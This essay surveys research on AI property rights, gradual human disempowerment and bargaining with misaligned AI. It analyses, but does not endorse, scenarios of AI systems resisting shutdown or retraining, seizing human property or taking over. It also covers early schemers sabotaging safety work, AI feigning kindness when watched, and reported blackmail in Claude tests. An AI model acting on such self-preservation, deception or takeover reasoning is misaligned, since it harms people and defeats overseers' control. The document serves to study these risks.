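Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AIs would respect human property if they had property of their own to lose. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize all the property in Alaska, which is worth roughly $1 trillion even excluding what the federal government owns. They could amend the constitution to allow it, and they would easily win a civil war. His main answer is that everyone else would wonder whether their property would be taken next. People who expect to lose what they own have little reason to work or invest, so there would soon be less for anyone to buy.

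He supports this with the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish most private property between 1918 and 1921. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so expropriation wasn't the only cause. The Bolsheviks also took property from almost everyone, so the case is only loosely comparable to taking it from one clearly marked group.

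Assadi thinks secure property is a focal point, a rule that people follow because they expect everyone else to follow it. It doesn't depend on affection or equal strength, so it could protect humans who did no useful work and lived entirely on rents and dividends. It doesn't depend on instinct either, since hunter-gatherers often forced good hunters to share their kills and sometimes murdered those who refused. If humans came to respect private property because large societies need it, AI systems might do so for the same reason.

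The economist Robin Hanson had made a related point in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He argued that if you were choosing a country to retire to, you would care less about whether its people shared your values than about whether they obeyed laws that protected your savings. In his view, humans should likewise want robots to obey the law, and to keep the peace with humans using the same law they use among themselves. Assadi tries to explain why robots would keep obeying that law once nobody could make them.

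Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, objects that AI systems could protect everyone who still contributes and dispossess everyone who doesn't, without giving any useful AI reason to fear the same treatment.

Assadi replies that the useful AIs would one day stop being useful too. In his example, weak, medium and strong AI systems all have jobs, but as newer systems appear, the weak ones eventually have savings and no work, like the humans. If they foresee this, they should oppose any rule that lets others take property from the useless. AI systems that hoped to retire would have the same reason, though he doesn't rely much on that possibility.

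This works only if AI systems expect others to overtake them. An AI that could keep upgrading itself would have less to fear. Assadi asks why humans couldn't keep upgrading too, and Filan answers that engineers can inspect and alter an AI much more easily than a brain. The AI systems with the most to fear would also be the weakest, so their objections would protect humans only if the stronger systems still needed their cooperation.

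### Rules that would leave humans out

AI systems could also keep property secure among themselves under a rule that excluded humans. Assadi considers three such rules, which would protect the property of a single superintelligence, the AI systems that coordinate best, or all AI systems.

A single superintelligence far ahead of everyone would have nobody to reassure. Assadi thinks such a lead would probably require an explosion in which AI rapidly improves its own software. In a model by the researchers Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, an explosion happens if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. Assadi puts the chance that recent AI progress meets this condition at about 50%. But developers were also adding computing power and data while making that progress, and an explosion would be too fast for anyone to build many more chips, so he puts the chance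 of an explosion at 5–10%.

Even if he is right about that, one ruler could emerge more slowly by beating its competitors. Salib and Goldstein add that millions of copies of one system would in effect be a single decision-maker if they shared goals and could coordinate. A world with a huge number of AI systems might therefore contain very few independent owners.

Different AI systems might coordinate so well that they wouldn't need a property system that included humans. But Assadi points to two obstacles to coordination, even between perfectly rational parties: they know things they can't safely reveal, and they may be unable to bind their future selves. Some researchers hope that AI systems could overcome both by showing one another their code, but neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside. The parties could also jointly build another AI, which Assadi calls a treaty bot,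 to enforce their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it.

AI systems might be able to exclude humans by coordinating much better than humans do, even if they coordinate imperfectly. Assadi replies that large differences in skill don't usually lead to theft. Amazon organises hundreds of thousands of people and could outmanoeuvre a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't take his ice cream. However, a state stronger than Amazon also protects the seller. If AI systems ran the courts and the police, humans would have no such protector.

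The simplest rule would protect every AI and no human. Assadi doubts that AI systems would choose it, because most natural divisions between groups never lead to war and AI systems might prefer coalitions that included some humans. He thinks AI systems would be more tempted by this rule if humans treated them as slaves, since slave revolts have sometimes ended in indiscriminate massacres of free people. Giving AI systems rights would make it less obvious that all AIs are on one side and all humans on the other.

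This last rule seems to be the biggest problem for his argument. An AI knows that it will never become human, so taking property from humans needn't set a precedent that threatens it. It would have reason to worry only if it expected other AI systems to treat the precedent as permission to rob anyone weak or useless.

### What happened to people outside the system

Colonial Tasmania is the most plausible case Assadi knows of in which taking everything from a group served the interests of those who did it. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its people had much simpler technology than the Europeans who arrived around 1800. In his account, the settlers found no authorities they could negotiate with. They killed many of the inhabitants in a brief war and then removed the survivors to a penal colony, where most of them died. (Aboriginal Tasmanians do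 have descendants today.)

Assadi concludes that humans would be in most danger if they suddenly faced a separate and extremely powerful society of AI systems, and safer if many kinds of AI developed gradually inside companies and institutions that also included people. This seems right, but Tasmania also shows a weakness in his argument. The settlers took an entire island while their own property stayed secure, because nobody thought a settler's farm would be next.

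Sharing a legal system does not always protect people either. The Cherokees had treaties with the United States and had taken up the kind of farming that its government encouraged. In the 1830s the Jackson administration took their land anyway. Assadi argues that this was a mistake, since other tribes became less willing to trust American offers and the wars that followed were worse. But the seizure did not end property rights among white Americans.

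Salib and Goldstein mention a case where the damage did spread. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of rich merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Anyone who had lent money to an imprisoned merchant lost it, so foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones. Assadi expects expropriation to backfire in this way when its victims have debts and contracts with everyone else. Still, the harm to trade didn't stop the Inquisition.

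Conquerors rarely took everything. Some Indian royal houses, for example, kept their lands under British rule. Humans under AI rule might also keep some of their property, but if the AI could choose how much to leave them, they would keep it only with the AI's permission. They would have leverage only to the extent that taking that property would leave the AI worse off than letting them keep it.

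### A game in which both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein ask which rights would keep AI systems from fighting humans. They treat humans as one player and AI systems as another, and start from current law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. If an AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company would like to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI couldn't achieve anything it wants if it were switched off, so it has a reason to resist. Governments would help the owner, which gives the AI a reason to disable them too. Each side also expects the other to strike back, so a limited attack would be dangerous.

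They attach illustrative numbers to the possible outcomes:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

A human attack here can be as simple as shutting the AI down or retraining it. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI holds back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humans do better by attacking whatever the AI does, and the same is true for the AI. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if both had held back.

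Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, since it already expects humans to switch it off. A right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose humans make an obedient AI work for them and would get 5,000 by treating it as badly as they liked. They could give up a little over 1,000 to treat it better. The AI would then do better by obeying than by fighting, and humans would still have more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. If humans could get only 3,999 from the AI, giving up 1,000 would leave them with 2,999, so they would do better to leave it alone. The AI would also know that humans could take the right back later.

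The two sides couldn't rely on a peace treaty either, because if one of them broke it and won, no independent court would be left to hear the case.

### What contracts would change

Courts can, however, enforce small deals. Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time, then make another deal the next week. It would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue so that people couldn't force it to accept bad terms by threatening to destroy it.

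Each such deal is worth only 3 to each side in the model, but trade can continue, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 deals each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a successful surprise attack. Peace is therefore the better choice if both sides expect to trade for at least that long.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones. They say that including it would generally just mean that more deals were necessary. But if each deal is worth *d* times as much as the one before, the value of trading for ever is:

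3 / (1 − *d*)

This is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. A player who discounts the future by more than 0.06% per deal would do better to attack, however long trade could go on. With one deal a day, the limit is about 20% a year, and many investors discount the future by less than that. With one deal a year, the limit is 0.06% a year, so only an extremely patient player would choose peace. In the model, the winner of a war also gets a fixed prize, although a victorious AI could keep producing things with whatever it had captured.

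Even when trade is worth more, each side still has to trust the other. If one side expects an attack, it does better to attack as well, so both peace and war can sustain themselves. Let *p* be the chance that the other side will cooperate and *C* the total value of long-term trade. Cooperating is better if:

*pC* > 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*)

If *C* is 6,000, each side must think there is more than a 50% chance that the other will cooperate, but about 17% is enough if *C* is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant rights early, while they could still force AI systems to work for nothing. Giving up the profit from that work would be a believable sign that humans meant to cooperate.

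They also cite studies of human conflict. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results support the idea that trade can reduce conflict, but the people studied had broadly similar abilities, and neither side could have replaced the other with copies of itself.

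How much humans could demand depends on the AI's chance of winning a war and how much the war would destroy. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave them more than that. If the AI instead had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, the AI would expect about 98% from fighting, and humans could bargain for at most 2%. If the AI were certain to win without any destruction, humans could bargain for nothing.

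Salib and Goldstein say their proposal fails in that last case if the AI also has no use for human work. They intend it for moderately powerful AI systems, which have something to lose by fighting. Rights might even help such a system become too strong, since it could spend its earnings to improve itself. They would therefore ban AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight and deny them the right to copy themselves freely. They also suggest preparing a way to cripple advanced chip production, so that even a victorious AI would lose something valuable.

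This proposal will usually not work once an AI has seized effectively all power. Humans would keep some leverage only if they could still destroy something the AI valued, or if the AI still needed them for something.

### Keeping rights but losing power

Humans could also keep their legal rights while those rights mattered less and less. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. First, people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Second, these systems can't work without people, which has kept them from drifting too far from what people need. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society anyone has seen has depended on people.

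In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms produce what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money by working. If AI systems did the work, this income would go to their owners or to the AI systems themselves. A firm that insisted on human oversight of every decision would lose business to faster rivals. People would also have less reason to train for jobs that AI might soon do, which would make it harder to keep humans in those jobs.

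People could grow richer while this happened. Suppose humans own everything at first but spend much of what their property earns, so their wealth grows by 5% a year. AI systems reinvest nearly everything, and total wealth grows by 30% a year. After 20 years humans would be about 2.7 times as rich as before but would own only 1.4% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. This could happen even if courts enforced every title deed, because owners could have to sell their land to pay for food.

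Culture also depends on people. Beliefs that ruin the communities holding them tend to disappear with those communities, which limits the harm they can do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit would weaken if AI systems could keep ideas in circulation by themselves. A small example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with Sydney online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can now imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Human culture might also lose influence even as it flourishes. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

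Votes matter partly because governments also need voters to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, think this dependence is a large part of why states came to give people schools and political rights. Even dictators need human police. A state that got its revenue from AI companies and used AI systems as officials and soldiers could still hold elections, but it would have much less to fear from ignoring the result.

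Humans might end up like foreign companies or immigrants without citizenship, who can often own property and enforce contracts in a country where they can't vote. Salib and Goldstein note that governments seldom tax such groups so heavily that their rights become worthless, because the country gains from doing business with them. An AI government would have the same reason to protect humans who still contributed something. People who lived entirely on rents would have less protection, because the government could take their property without losing any work.

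Losses in one of these areas would speed up losses in the others. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing workers to spend some of that profit on lobbying and on changing public opinion. Looser rules would then let them replace more workers and earn more. A government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes would have less reason to stop this, and could use AI to influence people's beliefs, making it harder for them to organise against the government. People could try to use politics to defend their economic position, or culture to defend their political power, but their influence over all three would be weakening at the same time.

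The paper describes a mechanism but doesn't estimate how fast it would work or how likely it is. Its strongest evidence is that societies have always needed human work. It is less clear how quickly institutions would stop serving people once that need disappeared, because laws and habits can outlast their original causes.

### Would people notice the difference?

One reply is that most people would lose very little power, because they have so little now. Someone with an ordinary job can't steer the economy, and if she resigns, someone else will do her work. Her vote almost never decides an election. Engineers she will never meet choose which technologies change her life. She might not mind much if AI systems made these decisions instead, especially if she became far richer and healthier. The descendants of European aristocrats have lost nearly all their families' political power, but most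 would rather have modern medicine than their ancestors' authority.

This is a good reply to the idea that losing control must make daily life worse, but it is less convincing about what people can do together. Although one vote changes almost nothing, millions can remove a government, and a general strike can stop a country. Permanent disempowerment would end this collective power too, and people's children couldn't get it back if the AI systems later began to treat them badly.

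Whether people stayed comfortable would also depend on how hard AI systems competed with one another. As humans' share of the economy shrank, AI systems would gain less by taking it, so they might leave it alone. But if each was under pressure to use all the energy it could get, even a tiny share would be worth taking. AI systems might agree to limit this competition. Long distances between them and strong defences could also make each secure enough to spare something for humans.

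Greenblatt and another AI safety researcher, Fabien Roger, think gradual disempowerment is a real problem but not an existential threat by itself. Greenblatt argues that AI systems aligned with a person or organisation would at some point start working on the problem for them. A loyal AI that understood politics and economics better than any human could warn you that you were losing influence and help you keep it.

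Kulveit and colleagues don't think aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would be enough. One of them gives the example of several small states in an arms race, each with a loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race or find cleverer ways to threaten one another. The co-author isn't certain which would happen, and thinks the answer depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

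The same person compares humanity to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some monkeys have human advocates who sincerely represent them. But the advocates spend time looking after monkeys, so they earn less than humans who work only for themselves, and they gradually lose influence. Other people keep bidding for the forest or raising taxes on it. Even monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell their land, and then they run out of money paying rent.

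Loyal AI systems might also be loyal to only a few people, leaving almost everyone else without a say. One commenter who shares Greenblatt and Roger's view accepts that humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled if a billionaire used obedient AI to take control of the Earth and killed almost everyone else.

Greenblatt's reply would be much weaker after a takeover by misaligned AI, because AI systems loyal to humans would have lost or never existed. People would have to defend their property and votes against far more capable rivals without an equally capable adviser.

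## Could human choices and arguments still move a superintelligence?

An AI that didn't need people's work, property or votes might still choose to give weight to what they want. For this influence to mean anything, people's choices would have to remain their own even though the AI could predict and steer them. The AI would also need some reason to care about those choices.

### Choices that something else carries out

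Suppose a woman lives under a superintelligence that correctly predicts her decisions and arranges everything to fit them, so that dinner arrives just as she starts to want it. Her decisions might seem to no longer have any effect.

Nesov disagrees in his essay *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*. He thinks this is the old puzzle about free will and determinism. The physical world already carries out every movement you make, yet you still make decisions. In his view, agency requires influence over an action, and you don't lose that influence just because something else also influences the action, predicts it or performs it for you. A barista who starts making a regular's coffee when he sees her cross the street hasn't chosen her drink, because a good enough predictor would have made tea if she had switched to tea.

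But a superintelligence could also change what she wants. Nesov contrasts people with computer programs. A machine running a chess program has to make the moves the code produces, because otherwise it would not be running that program. People are less self-contained, since different teachers, friends and accidents could have led the same woman to very different decisions. A superintelligence could choose influences that led her to whatever decisions it liked.

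His solution is to consider all the lives she might lead, under every possible set of influences. Her actions in any one life depend on what happens to her in it, but the whole collection depends only on her, so nothing the AI does to her in the real world can change it. He then removes the lives in which somebody rewrites her brain or manipulates her. Some of the remaining lives contain no superintelligent AI at all, and in others her ability to think improves gradually and without intrusion. Her decisions across all the remaining lives show what she would legitimately choose.

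For example, a person might tell the AI that she wants to give up her body and become an upload. If she makes the same choice in most of the lives where no one manipulates her, the request is her own. If she makes it only after someone brilliant at persuasion has spent months persuading her, the AI has reason to doubt it, especially if the AI itself did the persuading.

On this view, even a superintelligence couldn't simply make a person's decisions for her. To find out what she would decide, it would have to work through how she would decide it, and if it helped her too much, the answer would be partly its own. Nesov concludes that the existence of something smarter doesn't make human judgement unnecessary. The AI could still ignore people, but not because their decisions had stopped making sense.

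People might even have influence without being awake. An AI that held only people's stored brain scans could work out what they would have decided and act on those decisions. Nesov accepts this kind of conclusion. He describes a humanity that might exist only in a superintelligence's imagination, and suspects the idea is too transhumanist for most readers.

### Who picks the lives?

A commenter on the essay objects that people could lose their free will in a more ordinary way, by leaving decisions to the AI and never developing the skills to make them. Controlling short-term urges may be one of those skills. Nesov's method could avoid this problem by considering lives in which the woman had no AI to rely on. But the AI would then be following a version of her that might have existed, and could overrule what she actually wants. If she asked for another week of games and the AI replied that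 a more practised version of her would go back to her studies, she might not recognise this as her own decision.

Somebody also has to decide which lives are free of manipulation. It isn't obvious whether a strict religious upbringing, advertising or a very persuasive spouse counts as manipulation. Nesov concedes that people could differ on this, on what options the lives should contain, and on how to combine their results. He would mostly leave these questions to the person too. She would keep answering them within the lives until her answers and the selection of lives agreed.

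More than one selection could pass this test. Suppose the AI starts with lives in which she grew up in a devout village. In those lives she might conclude that secular universities corrupt people, and exclude any life in which she attended one. If the AI starts with lives in which she went to university, she might exclude the lives in the village. She would approve of the selection in either case, but the two selections could give different answers about whether she should become an upload. The AI would have to choose between them, so it could get the answer it preferred without ever speaking to her.

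On some questions, such as whether a person wants to be killed, almost any reasonable selection would lead to the same answer. The AI would have the most freedom on questions where people's values depend on their upbringing, which probably include most of the big questions about what a civilisation should become.

Nesov's essay explains what it would mean for an AI to follow human decisions, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to do so. Other writers have tried to offer one by addressing the AI directly.

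### Letters to a future AI

The 2021 version of Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* offers around 40 arguments for sparing humanity. James D. Miller and three co-authors published another letter in 2023, which Chakrabarti (2025) revised as *epistle to the successor*. The letters are meant mainly for an AI that is indifferent to humans, so they appeal mostly to its own interests.

**Option value.** An AI that spares humanity can still kill everyone later, but an AI that kills everyone may not be able to undo it. Let *p* be the chance that it later finds a use for living humans, *V* the value of that use and *c* what it gives up by keeping them. Keeping them is worthwhile if:

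*pV* > *c*

If *c* is a billionth of the AI's resources and *V* is a thousandth, *p* only has to be more than one in a million. Turchin therefore advises the AI to put off all irreversible acts until it has stopped improving itself and fully explored the universe. But *p* would change as the AI learned more, and a superintelligence might soon be almost certain that it had no use for humans. Keeping a few thousand people in a shelter would also preserve most of the option value, so this is a weak argument for keeping billions alive.

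**Uncertainty about being watched.** Besides raising the possibility that the AI is in a simulation, the letters warn that its makers may have hidden code in it that will harm it if it turns on them. Turchin adds that the AI can't safely search for this code, because searching might trigger it. An AI still running on its original code might worry about this, but much less after it had rebuilt itself. An AI that suspects it is being watched also has a reason only to *appear* kind. Turchin recognises this, and says the AI would merely pretend if the signs of a test were too obvious.

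**Reputation.** Other AIs or aliens might trust an AI more if it had treated its makers well. Chakrabarti points out that the AI may also send agents to distant stars, where the speed of light would limit its control over them. Sparing its makers could help establish a norm that protected it from them. But the agents might see no similarity between killing humans and killing an AI. Chakrabarti notes that human intuitions about norms come from beings with short lives and similar minds, and probably won't apply to an AI without major changes.

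**Moral doubt.** There might be a universal morality that the AI hasn't discovered yet, or a programming error might have reversed one of its goals. Turchin tells the AI that its creators know the correct version of its goals, which it will never learn if it kills everyone. This would persuade an AI that wanted to do what its makers intended, but one that only wanted paperclips would have no reason to care what they had meant. Moral reflection could also turn the AI against humanity. Chakrabarti invites it to consider "benevolent artificial anti-natalism", the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's idea that a kind superintelligence might conclude that humans would be better off not existing.

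Turchin accepts that many of his arguments are weak, but hopes that at least one will work. If 40 independent arguments each had a 1% chance of persuading the AI, the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

However, the arguments aren't independent. Many of them work only if the AI will act on a small chance of a large benefit, so an AI that ignored such chances would reject all of those. Turchin guesses that publishing the text raises humanity's chances of survival by on the order of 1%.

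### Would a superintelligence need to be told?

Chakrabarti admits that the AI will probably know his arguments already and be able to refute them. An argument can change someone's mind by supplying missing information or exposing a mistake, and humans are unlikely to do either for a superintelligence that has read everything they have written. Some of the arguments might still be sound, but if option value, for example, is a good reason to keep humans, a superintelligence will keep them whether or not anyone writes to it.

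Turchin's answer is to reach the AI earlier. He writes mainly for what he calls a "Young AI", which has started improving itself but isn't yet superintelligent. It might not have thought everything through, and he suggests that it could save computing power by sparing people now and settling the hard questions once it controlled a galaxy. This makes the letters more plausible, but only for a short period. Turchin also considers that period the most dangerous, because rivals would be pressuring the AI and people might still try to stop it.

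Even if the letters worked, they wouldn't give humans much power. Chakrabarti asks the AI not to kill or enslave people, make them suffer much more than they do now, or ruin the environment they need. He explicitly allows it to control the future of the reachable universe, as long as this is very unlikely to cause any of those harms. Turchin suggests that the AI spend a millionth of its resources on benevolence. For an AI that ruled a galaxy, this would be the energy of about 100,000 stars, which could support an enormous number of people, but the AI would decide how to use it. The closest thing in the letters to a request for influence is Chakrabarti's request that the AI consult a reasonably large number of thoughtful humans, but it could ignore their advice.

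### Shaping an AI through what it reads

Chakrabarti also wants his letter to become training data. It could then affect an AI without persuading it, because language models may pick up expectations from their training text about how AI systems behave. Turchin worried about this kind of influence too, because he thought much of the existing writing on AI safety could look to a young AI like instructions for taking over the world.

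Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such writing affects a model's behaviour. They trained four language models from scratch, changing only the text about AI. Two of the models received extra documents, about 1% of their training text, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in difficult situations. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The extra documents covered only some of these scenarios.

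| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices in scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples therefore had a much larger effect than bad ones. All four models then received the same further training, including safety training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The models were small, and choosing between two written answers is very different from acting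 in the world.

The AI company Anthropic reports similar effects in its own tests of its Claude models. According to Euronews (2026), the company blamed Claude's use of blackmail in some tests on internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. It says later models never used blackmail during tests. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* credits part of the improvement in Claude's behaviour to documents about its intended principles and stories about AIs behaving admirably. In a more technical post, Anthropic describes training a model on a small set of conversations in which it advised people about ethical dilemmas. The model's rate of misbehaviour fell to zero in tests where it had to use tools to deal with a dilemma itself.

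*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) also concludes that training on documents is especially effective for robust alignment, though its researchers lacked the computing power to compare it cleanly with training on instructions and answers.

Other experiments suggest that the effect of documents can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, researchers gave models documents favouring one motive, then examples of behaviour that either of two motives could explain. In simple cases, the documents determined which motive the model adopted. But the effect disappeared when a tiny fraction of the later examples pointed to the other motive. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found that values learned from documents may show up in behaviour only after further training. After the first stage of training, a model trained from the start to have certain values scored 2.8 points better than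 an ordinary model on a test of misalignment. After both models were trained on example conversations, the gap was 18.2 points.

These results offer some support for shaping a future AI through its training data, but not much for doing it with a letter. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of good examples, roughly 550,000 times the length of a 10,000-token letter. Their documents also showed AI systems doing the right thing and explaining why, while the letters address the AI as something that may be about to exterminate humanity. If models learn to behave as people describe them, such letters might even do slight harm.

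An AI that had taken over would choose its own training data. Today's models often change an answer when a user tells them to, partly because developers trained them to follow instructions. After a takeover, an AI might no longer follow human instructions.

### Who would persuade whom?

Researchers can't test whether humans could persuade a superintelligence, but they have measured how well current AI persuades humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved people's opinions, compared with a non-political chat,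 and how many more points the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

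The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Coaching let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations, but they still lost. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

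The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could provide. It averaged 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims also tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

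These effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Nor was there a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The conversations were also between strangers, about questions on which many people could easily be persuaded.

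Still, an AI that ruled the world could talk to people every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would make the effect last. It could also be far more persuasive than current models. This matters for granted influence because an AI could persuade people to want certain things and then grant every request they made. People would feel in charge even though many of their wishes came from the AI. Requiring the AI to write slowly and briefly might help, but after a takeover people could do this only if the AI agreed.

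### A kind ruler who could stop

Suppose the AI doesn't manipulate anyone. It has granted every human request for 10,000 years, including requests it thought foolish, but it could stop tomorrow. On the republican view of freedom as non-domination, people who depend on the AI's permission are no freer than a slave whose kind master lets him go where he likes.

This dependence could affect people even if the AI never refused anything. They might avoid requests that could annoy it, or praise it more than they wanted to. If it did refuse something, they could only ask again, because they would have no court to appeal to and no way to remove it.

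A republican would object to people living at an AI's discretion, however predictable the AI was. You might reply that what matters is how likely it is to interfere. If its goals are so stable that the chance is one in a trillion, people can plan their lives with more confidence than citizens of any democracy today. This is a strong reply about safety, but the republican would say it misses the point, which is people's status.

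Nesov's comparison between a superintelligence and the physical world also becomes less helpful here. Gravity limits what people can do, but it has no will and can't decide to withdraw a favour. His argument shows that a decision can still be yours when something else carries it out, but not that you are independent of whatever carries it out, because a choice can be entirely your own and still take effect only with a ruler's permission.

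### If the AI bound itself

Suppose the AI edits its goals so that it must carry out whatever people decide about the Earth, gives every successor the same goals, and destroys its ability to change them back. The techniques that could keep a tyranny in place for millions of years might also make this promise last as long. The influence the AI had granted people would then become independent leverage, because the promise would bind the AI.

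This would remove most of the republican objection within the area the promise covered. The kind master is a threat because he could change his mind, and this AI couldn't. But somebody would still have to interpret the promise. If the AI alone decided what counted as a decision by "people", it would keep some discretion, and it might reinterpret the word after humans had changed a great deal. People might also be unable to check that the promise was irrevocable. They could then be free without knowing it, and keep flattering the AI even though it could no longer go back on its promise.

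The content of the promise also matters. The promise in Matolcsi's proposal would protect people on Earth from interference but wouldn't oblige the AI to do anything they asked. A promise to obey them would give them more power, but if it covered only the Earth, they would still have no say over the rest of the universe.

Republican theorists also want people to control the power they live under, but the AI would have written the promise alone. It could partly correct this by including a procedure for people to amend the promise. A very persuasive AI could then talk them into giving it up, unless the promise also limited how the AI could talk to them.

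## What could humans fix in place before losing control?

People could bargain over what AI systems promise them while those systems could still lose a fight. An AI that already ruled the world would set the terms of any promise itself. Any bargain made earlier would have to hold after people had lost the power to enforce it.

Some of the measures researchers propose would mainly help prevent a takeover, and would lapse if one happened anyway. Others could leave humans with something afterwards, if whoever held power had a reason to honour them. The support for all of these measures consists of arguments, illustrative arithmetic and one small experiment with a language model.

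### Why bargaining power runs out

The best time to agree to share power is before anyone knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes this point about the United States and China, but the arithmetic would be the same for humans and an AI. Suppose the winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both sides care about the order of magnitude of what they get, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. If one side has a chance *p* of winning, the contest is worth as much to it as a guaranteed:

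10,000^*p* units

At even odds that is only 100 units, so both sides would much prefer an equal split of 5,000 each. The stronger side would accept an equal split until its chance of winning reached about 92%. At 99%, it would want at least 9,120 units, leaving at most 880 for the other side. At 99.9%, it would leave at most about 92.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers the position of an early schemer, a misaligned AI that hides its real aims and acts strategically to further them. An early schemer has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, either by itself or through a successor that shares its goals, and it expects more capable systems to replace it. It could sabotage safety research and hope that a later AI takes over, but the later AI might want something quite different and have no reason to reward it.

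Humans can make the early AI a better offer because they already exist and can negotiate openly. Suppose they have a 60% chance of staying in control, a later AI has a 39% chance of taking over, and the early AI has 1%. With the early AI's help, the later one's chance would fall to 10%. Humans promise the early AI 5% of everything if they stay in control. The expected shares are then:

| | Without a deal | With a deal |
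|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% | 90% × 95% = 85.5% |
| Early AI | 1% | 90% × 5% = 4.5% |
| Later AI | 39% | 10% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why even an AI that wants as much as possible might side with humans while it is weak. Redwood Research guesses that a misaligned AI's prospects would improve drastically once it could do all AI research by itself. If progress were very fast, humans might have hardly any time to bargain. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes a jump from AI that its developers can control without paying it to AI that no payment they could credibly promise would satisfy.

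Nesov thinks this period could last longer than people usually expect, because AI systems might want to prolong it. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he notes that the first AGIs could transform the world without being much more intelligent than the cleverest humans, since they would think faster, copy themselves and pool what they learned. But if they didn't know how to align a superintelligence with their own goals, building one would be as dangerous for them as for people. Influential groups of AGIs might therefore stop anyone from building one, perhaps for decades.

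Redwood Research points out that an early misaligned AI would also have to align its successor in secret, and might not have had time to work out what it wanted the successor to value.

A commenter on Nesov's essay expects any real AGI to favour faster progress. An AI might be content for a smarter system to replace its present values with better ones. Nesov also accepts that one reckless company could build superintelligence before the AGIs organise a pause. Even if the AGIs did organise one, humans would gain time and perhaps some allies, but not control. He expects the AGIs to have the advantage in any conflict, while people voluntarily hand over more and more control.

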